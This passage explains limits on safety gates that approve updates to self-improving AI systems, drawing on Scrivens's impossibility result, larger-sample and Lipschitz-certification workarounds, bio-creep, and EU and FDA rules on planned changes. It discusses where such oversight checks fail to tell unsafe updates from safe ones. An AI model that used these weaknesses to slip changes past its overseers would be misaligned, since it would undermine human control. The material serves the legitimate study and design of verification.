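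### Can a finite budget support endless updates?

The table of clean trials suggests that a learner with a fixed risk budget may gradually stop improving. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies this problem with two conditions. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that a gate accepts the $n$th update if it is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. The conditions are

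$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty .$$

The first keeps the total risk finite, and the second excludes gates that eventually reject almost everything. Scrivens proves that a gate cannot meet both if it classifies updates by their measured features and $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p > 1$. The proof assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap in these features, and that a measure of the difference between their distributions, the Rényi divergence, is finite. It follows that

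$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\,b}$$

for constants $C$ and $b < 1$. If the divergence is finite at a high enough order, $b$ is close enough to 1 for the right-hand side to have a finite sum.

Suppose the gate uses a safety score that follows a bell curve for both safe and unsafe updates, with means one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate then accepts 19 per cent of safe updates with the first share of the factory's budget, and 0.02 per cent with the hundredth. Scrivens also calculates that when the $\delta_n$ add up to 1, the best gate accepts on average only about 87 of a million updates, even if all of them are safe.

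Safe and unsafe updates may be harder to tell apart in practice. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. At a separation of 0.08, a gate that accepts 5 per cent of unsafe updates accepts 5.9 per cent of safe ones. None of the 18 classifier configurations the paper tested met both conditions.

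The impossibility result does not apply to risk shares that fall more slowly, such as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, but the number of accepted updates still grows very slowly. Using larger test samples is a more useful way around the result. Running more trials separates safe updates from unsafe ones more clearly, so the divergence no longer has a fixed upper limit. For example, the factory could approve the hundredth controller if it fails at most 21 times in 5,400 trials. A controller with a failure rate of 1 per cent would pass with probability below the required 0.0003 per cent, while one with a rate of 0.1 per cent would almost certainly pass. The number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$ to maintain this performance.

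Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit and note that it can be avoided if the evidence grows. If the evidence from a single test can favour an improvement by a factor of at most $C$, the expected number of approvals is at most $C\delta$. In their simulations, with up to 512 observations per test, $C$ can be as large as $2^{512}$, so the limit has no practical effect. More trials do not help if they leave out conditions that the controller will later encounter.

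Scrivens proposes a different check, which proves that an update is safe instead of classifying it. Suppose engineers have verified that a controller always stays at least 4 kilowatts below its limit, and that changing its settings by one unit changes the draw by at most 2 kilowatts. Every controller within 2 units of the original is then safe under the conditions they verified. The gate can accept all of them without any risk of error, so it satisfies both of Scrivens's conditions. It can keep approving new variations indefinitely, but they all stay close to the original, which limits how much the controller can improve unless someone verifies a new starting point.

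This check also needs a valid Lipschitz constant, which is hard to obtain for a large network. Scrivens tested the check on GPT-2, a small language model, with a constant estimated from random changes. All 50 changes within the permitted distance were safe, but "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, stayed below twice its initial value. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, the formally derived limit allows about two training steps.

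### Planned changes and lapsing certificates

EU and US rules let companies make planned changes without a new approval each time. In the EU, Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains this exemption for systems that continue to learn, and it requires the provider to describe the planned changes in the technical documentation. In 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA the power to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A plan must include an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and a change outside the plan may need a new submission.

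Neither law limits the total probability of wrong approvals over a series of updates. Small losses can also accumulate when each test compares a new version only with the previous one. If a medical program may lose up to one percentage point of accuracy per update, ten approved updates can lower its accuracy by ten points. As Wu and colleagues recount, Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this gradual decline, known as bio-creep, in 2021 and developed approval rules that limit the number of bad updates over time. Comparing every version with the original as well would reveal such a decline.

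In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose certificates that lapse when the audited system changes materially. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system. A material change would automatically downgrade the certificate or flag it for review. Aviation and information security already have similar rules, but Brundage and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on which changes to an AI system are material. If every new version counted, the certificate of a controller that updates hourly would lapse every hour. It would have to depend instead on the approved update procedure and its test conditions, and lapse when either changes.
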